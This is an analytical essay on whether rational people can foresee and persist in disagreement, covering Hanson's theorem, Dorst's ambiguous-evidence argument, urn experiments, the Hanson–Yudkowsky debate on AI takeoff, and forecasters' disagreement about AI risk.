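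The result does not show which jurors are biased. In principle, they could compute an average error without private information, but the calculation may cover a vast number of possible states, and they make errors because they cannot do calculations that large. So they may have no practical way to find out. Hanson also assumes a common prior here, so a real dispute could come from differing priors rather than bias.

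Cowen and Hanson argue that people's limitations are a reason to listen more to others. A person's estimate depends partly on their mood, their recent thoughts and the method they happened to use. Someone who doesn't know which moods, thoughts and methods are most reliable should want to average over many of them, and another person's opinion comes from different ones. Biases need not cause disagreement either, if part of the mind can treat the rest as a source of data and correct for its errors, as a clear-headed chief executive might do with reports from unreliable staff.

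### Evidence that is hard to interpret

Hanson's theorem also assumes that information comes in partitions, so that people always know exactly what they have learned. In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst drops this assumption and argues that people can then rationally expect their own opinions to move in a particular direction.

His main example is a word puzzle. Haley sees a string of letters and blanks that depends on a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the string can be completed to make a word, such as P?A?ET for "planet". If it lands tails, no word fits. She has seven seconds to look, and would find a word half the time when there is one. Before looking, she gives heads a probability of 0.5.

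On the standard account, Haley learns only whether she found a word. If she did, she becomes certain of heads. If she didn't, which happens three quarters of the time, her probability falls to 1/3. The weighted average is 0.5, her starting probability, so she cannot expect her probability to rise or fall on average.

Dorst thinks this overlooks that letters that can form a word may look subtly more like one. Haley should respond to this even when she can't be sure she is seeing it. In his model, the rational probability of heads is 2/3 if there is a word she hasn't found and 1/3 if there is no word, but she can't tell which of these is the rational response to what she has seen. The average is now 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1, or about 0.58, so even before she starts, she can expect the rational probability of heads to rise.

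The new probabilities are also better than the standard ones, because they match them when Haley finds a word or there is no word, and are closer to the truth when there is a word she misses. Dorst holds that an update is rational only if the person would expect it to improve their accuracy and their decisions, and this one meets that requirement. He proves that, given this requirement, a rational person can expect their opinion to move in a particular direction only if the evidence is ambiguous, meaning it leaves them rationally unsure what they ought to think.

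An even simpler case shows how the partition assumption can fail. Suppose the state is equally likely to be good or bad. In the good state, someone learns that it is good. In the bad state, they learn nothing and don't notice that they have learned nothing. They therefore consider only the good state possible in the first case, but both states possible in the second. These two sets overlap, and Hanson's proof does not apply because it sums over the non-overlapping sets of a partition. The person's rational probability for the good state is 1 in the good state and 0.5 in the bad state, so it averages 0.75, although it started at 0.5.

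It follows that two people with a common prior could publicly foresee a disagreement. If Ann also starts at 0.5 and doesn't see the puzzle, she can tell Haley that Haley's rational probability will, on average, end up higher than Ann's is now. Haley can agree, and the prediction still holds. A third person who gets a solvable puzzle only on tails could expect their probability to fall, so the two puzzle-solvers' probabilities would diverge.

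A defender of the standard account can reply that Haley should correct for this. If she finds no word and notices her probability is 2/3, she could reason that 2/3 is rational only when there is a word, and become certain of heads. Dorst answers that knowing your opinion is different from knowing that it is rational. Haley may know her probability is 2/3 and still suspect it should be 1/3. The dispute therefore depends on whether a rational person can always tell what their evidence supports, which Hanson's model assumes.

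## What does foreseen disagreement show about people who argue and forecast?

In an example from Cowen and Hanson, John and Mary both see a car speed away. John tells Mary that it was about six years old, and she answers that it was about three. Mary can usually predict that John's next estimate will be above three, they point out. He may come down to five, but he is unlikely to go to two. They conclude that John isn't making full use of the information in Mary's estimate. People in an argument openly make predictions like Mary's all the time.

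This concerns the more likely direction of disagreement, while Hanson's theorem restricts the average direction, but the distinction makes little difference here. If John answered "five" in four cases out of five, his other answers would have to average minus five years for his overall average to equal Mary's three.

Cowen and Hanson also say that disagreement persists in the laboratory, citing an unpublished 2004 experiment by Hanson and William Nelson. They don't describe its design or give any figures, and the paper reporting it does not appear in Hanson's list of publications, so the citation adds little evidence beyond everyday observation.

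### An experiment with a shared prior

Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, gave 48 undergraduates a common prior by showing them four urns and choosing one at random. Each urn had one compartment of red and green balls and another of black and white balls. Three out of four balls in each compartment were the same color. The majority colors were green and white in urn A, red and black in B, green and black in C, and red and white in D. The students bet on whether the chosen urn belonged to the pair A and B or the pair C and D.

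Each student privately saw one ball from the red and green compartment. That ball alone was useless for the bet, since red suggested B or D, which belong to different pairs. The six students in a session then watched 14 more draws together. In half of the rounds, all of these came from the black and white compartment. If most were black, the urn was probably B or C, so a student who had seen red would lean towards B and one who had seen green would lean towards C. The shared evidence therefore increased their disagreement, even if they all reasoned correctly. In the other half, the public draws came from both compartments, and disagreement faded as the shared evidence outweighed each student's private ball.

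The students bet after every draw. They then saw the total bets that all six had placed on each pair, and bet one last time. These totals should have been enough for Bayesians who knew each other to be Bayesians to agree, but some disagreement remained in 9 of the 24 rounds. On average, students gave their own earlier bets more than twice the weight of other people's. They should have trusted the group more, because most bets had favoured the correct pair in 21 of the 24 cases. Andreoni and Mylovanov conclude that people discount evidence when it reaches them through other people's choices, but not when they see it directly.

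Much of the effect came from about a fifth of the students, who had favoured one pair after the first ball, when they had no reason to. They gave their own bets more than ten times the weight of other people's. Students who had bet correctly on the first ball gave their own bets about 50% more weight than other people's, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In a blog post, *Disagreement Experiment*, Hanson interprets this as showing that most students discounted the others about correctly, given that some of the others were very poor reasoners. He thinks the problem is that the poor reasoners don't realise they are poor reasoners. The figures fit this, but they are too imprecise to rule out that the better students gave their own bets two or three times the proper weight.

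The experiment shows that people can keep disagreeing after an experimenter has given them the same prior, and it suggests that they doubt each other's reasoning. It did not test Hanson's theorem directly, because no student had to predict another student's bet.

### The argument that typical disagreement is dishonest

Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement "dishonest" when it arises mainly because people break standards of reasoning that they profess and hold others to. This doesn't require lying, and most people in an argument believe what they are saying. The definition also means that Cowen and Hanson don't have to decide which differences between priors are rational. They need only ask which differences people themselves accept as rational.

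Their argument begins with the observation that almost any two people can quickly find a subject they disagree about. Intelligent people seem to disagree as much as anyone else. People who have learned the theory still disagree, even with each other, so ignorance of it is not a good explanation. People also could not inherit a separate opinion on every subject, because there are more possible subjects than human DNA can encode.

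But people could inherit a single belief that has the same effect, that they reason better than others. Someone's first opinion on a subject depends partly on chance, such as their mood or how they first heard the question phrased. If everyone has a self-favouring prior, a belief held without evidence that they are the better reasoner, they will tend to keep these first opinions when they meet someone who disagrees. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the ten leaders of their field.

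Self-favouring priors can be consistent. John can believe that he reasons better than Mary while accepting that, if he had been Mary, he would have believed the opposite. Oddly, his judgement then depends on which of the two he is, even after he accounts for their intelligence, education and experience. Hanson's argument about the origins of priors, described earlier, also counts against such a belief.

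Finally, people object to self-favouring beliefs in others. They complain about the school administrator who thinks his own son deserves the prize, or the manager who trusts his own judgement on an engineering question over that of better-qualified staff. The critics usually accept that these people are sincere, but object that their beliefs are convenient and poorly supported. If most disagreements depend on such beliefs, most people are doing what they criticise in others.

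Cowen and Hanson think self-deception hides this from them. A logical contradiction is hard to deny once somebody points it out, but anyone can blame a disagreement on the other person. They also think many people want other things more than the truth. Confidence helps a salesman sell, and an original opinion makes an academic look clever. Several academics told Cowen and Hanson that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest or make them less human.

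Much of the argument rests on this claim about motives, as an early exchange shows. Hanson had said that the paper took no side on which assumption was wrong. The programmer Hal Finney objected that it argued strongly against the assumption that people seek the truth. In his May 2001 reply, *Re: How You Do Not Tell the Truth*, Hanson (2001) conceded that the paper did take a side on that assumption.

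### How many honest pairs should there be?

Cowen and Hanson call a person "meta-rational" if that person honestly seeks the truth, forms opinions as the theory of disagreement requires, and keeps to the standards that most people apply to others. Two such people, once they had recognised each other, would no longer have disagreements that came from self-favouring priors. If there are N people, a fraction f of them are meta-rational, and each has C long conversations with random others, the expected number of such pairs is

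f²CN/2.

If one in ten thousand of two billion people were meta-rational, and each person had a hundred long conversations, a thousand pairs of meta-rational people would have talked at length. At the same rate, two million academics with a thousand conversations each would produce ten pairs. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, apart from possible cases of cult-like devotion. They conclude that meta-rational people must be extremely rare unless they cannot recognise each other, and that readers therefore have little reason to think themselves meta-rational.

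The calculation is weaker than it looks, because a thousand pairs would contain at most 2,000 people, or one person in a million. Somebody could easily go through life without hearing of any of them. On the same assumptions, a meta-rational person would have only about a 1% chance of ever having a long conversation with another. The lack of known pairs is better evidence against a larger fraction, such as one person in a hundred, for which the formula would give ten million pairs.

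It is also doubtful that meta-rational people would recognise each other. Cowen and Hanson expect them to, because their successive opinions would follow a random walk, unlike those of ordinary people. But almost any finite series of announced estimates could come from two Bayesians with a common prior. A listener would need to compare many conversations, and might still mistake a run of unusual evidence for stubbornness. Two people who agreed about nearly everything might also never examine enough subjects together for anyone, including themselves, to notice the agreement.

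People's complaints also don't prove what standards they hold. Someone who criticises the administrator for favouring his son may simply have seen the son's work. People can support a rule against judges hearing cases that involve their own interests because it guards against a known temptation, without holding that every belief must be independent of who holds it. The surveys show that many people overrate themselves, but not that this causes most disagreements about subjects such as history or economics.

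### Doubting the other person

One reply to Cowen and Hanson is that a person may have good grounds to doubt someone else's reasoning. Suppose Ann and Ben both start with a probability of 0.5 that the answer to a question is "yes". Ann has evidence that she thinks is four times as likely if the answer is "yes" as if it is "no", so she moves to 0.8. Ben has no evidence of his own and thinks Ann overrates hers, so he treats it as only twice as likely and moves to about 0.67. If Ann knows that he discounts her evidence, she can correctly tell him that he will end up below her.

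For this to happen, they must also disagree about how well Ann judges evidence. That is a question of fact too, and Cowen and Hanson argue that a lasting disagreement about it is just as much of a problem. Ann may know how carefully she checked her evidence, and Ben may have watched her make similar mistakes, but they could exchange estimates of her reliability as they would on any other question.

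Still, Ben may doubt other people's evidence without favouring himself. He may have found that people in general overrate their evidence, and discount his own by the same amount. Cowen and Hanson's standard forbids a discount that he applies only to other people and can't justify by anything he knows about them. An outsider who sees only that Ben didn't change his opinion can't tell which kind of discount he is applying.

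Ben could also have a defensible prior that differs from Ann's, as the previous section described. Even if they have the same prior, they may not know it. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* argues that the usual case for common priors supports only the claim that rational people start from the same prior, not that they know what it is or that the prior is common knowledge. If Ann thinks Ben's confidence might come from an unusual prior, she has less reason to treat it as evidence, even if neither of them thinks they are the better reasoner.

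### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Hanson had a long public disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and a leading writer among the rationalists, a community that tries to apply ideas like these to its own thinking. Both knew the theory well. Hanson had proved the theorem, and Cowen and Hanson thank Yudkowsky for comments in their paper.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how fast AI would advance. Yudkowsky thought that a single obscure AI might improve itself enough to dominate the world within weeks. Hanson expected the change to come through the wider economy, as machines took over more and more human work. He thought growth might become very fast, but that no single machine would leave all the others behind.

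In *True Sources of Disagreement*, posted on 8 December 2008, Yudkowsky guessed at why he and Hanson disagreed. He had expected the hard part to be finding the real reasons for each man's beliefs, which he thought each would have to do for himself. His main guess was that Hanson treated minds as sealed boxes, roughly like human workers but cheaper and more numerous. Yudkowsky was thinking about what would happen once somebody opened the box and began to redesign or speed up the mind inside.

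Hanson's stated objection was that Yudkowsky relied on "unvetted abstractions", concepts nobody had tested against experience. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a serious worry but doubted that it was Hanson's real reason. He thought Hanson's own model of growth with machine workers was no better tested. He also suspected that their feelings about the outcomes played a part, and admitted that Hanson could suspect the same of him.

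Two days later, in *The Mechanics of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky proposed conditions under which aspiring rationalists might still disagree after trading arguments. Hanson argued that if he knew Yudkowsky would persist only when one of these conditions clearly held, Yudkowsky's persistence would be evidence that it did hold, and Hanson should give way. So the conditions can justify continued disagreement only if at least one side doubts that the other is following them.

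Yudkowsky wrote that he doubted he and Hanson would finish the conversation, so he publicly expected the disagreement to last, and readers could see its direction. It did last, and the collected debate by Hanson and Yudkowsky includes a further debate from 2011. Comparing this with the theorem would require both men's probabilities for the same clearly defined event, and Yudkowsky's expectation of Hanson's later probability. What they wrote does fit Hanson's result about imperfect reasoners, which implies that people who share a prior and knowingly disagree must also disagree about each other's errors. Hanson questioned how Yudkowsky chose his abstractions, and Yudkowsky eventually questioned Hanson's choices too.

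Finding out who was right about AI would not show whether the disagreement was honest, because someone with a self-favouring prior can still be right. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later discussion of how their predictions had fared, one contributor thought a few questions already had a clear winner but preferred to wait before judging most of them.

### Forecasters of AI

Disagreement about AI is easier to measure in large groups of forecasters. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median for superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, was 0.38%. The participants had spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other.

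This gap does not violate Hanson's theorem. It is the difference between what two groups thought at one time, and it does not show what any member of one group expected a member of the other to think later.

The Institute's 2024 study of disagreement about AI risk came closer. It asked 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. At the end, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. By their own estimates, the answer to one of the best questions they found would close the gap by only about one percentage point.

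So the two sides could foresee a lasting disagreement, and everyone could see its direction. But a test of Hanson's theorem would need one person's expectation of another's later estimate. An estimate of how much the gap will shrink does not provide that, because it combines both sides' revisions.

Laboratory studies have partly tested whether people foresee disagreement. Agranov and Detkova asked people to predict others' revised beliefs, but those others never heard the predictions. In *Cognitive Ability and Perceived Disagreement in Learning*, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2023) had people revise their beliefs as they saw public evidence, and compared their actual disagreement with the disagreement they perceived. On average, subjects underestimated the disagreement. Those with higher cognitive ability perceived less of it, but they underestimated it too. This suggests that people may often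 fail to foresee a disagreement at all, which is a different failing from foreseeing one and announcing it.

### A proper test

A direct test could use pairs of forecasters. Suppose Ann gives an event a probability of 20%. The experimenter asks her what probability she expects Ben to give in a month, after he has been told whether she expects it to be above or below 20%. She says 3%. The experimenter tells Ben that Ann is at 20% and expects him to be lower, checks that he has understood, and asks for his probability a month later. If Ann and Ben were Bayesians with a common prior, and Ben could rely on what he was told, Ann's only honest answer would have been 20%.

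The experimenter should pay Ann according to the squared error of her prediction, because this rewards her for giving the average of Ben's possible answers instead of the most likely one. Ann might be wrong about Ben, so the test needs many pairs and many questions to see whether people who hear "lower" end up lower on average. In some pairs, the experimenter should keep Ann's prediction private. Comparing these pairs with the rest would show how far people move when they learn that somebody expects them to disagree. The test compares estimates with each other, so the experimenter doesn't have to wait until 2100 for the answer, though questions that resolve sooner would also let the experimenter reward Ben for accuracy.

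If Ann's predictions held up, they would show that people can publicly foresee their disagreements about AI, but the cause would remain unclear. Their priors might differ, or they might not trust each other. An experimenter could ask about draws from urns instead, as Andreoni and Mylovanov did, so that everyone starts with the same stated probabilities. To look for self-favouring priors, the experimenter could show Ann two equally good records of past forecasts, one her own and one a stranger's, and see whether she gives more weight to her own new estimates than to the stranger's equally well-supported ones.
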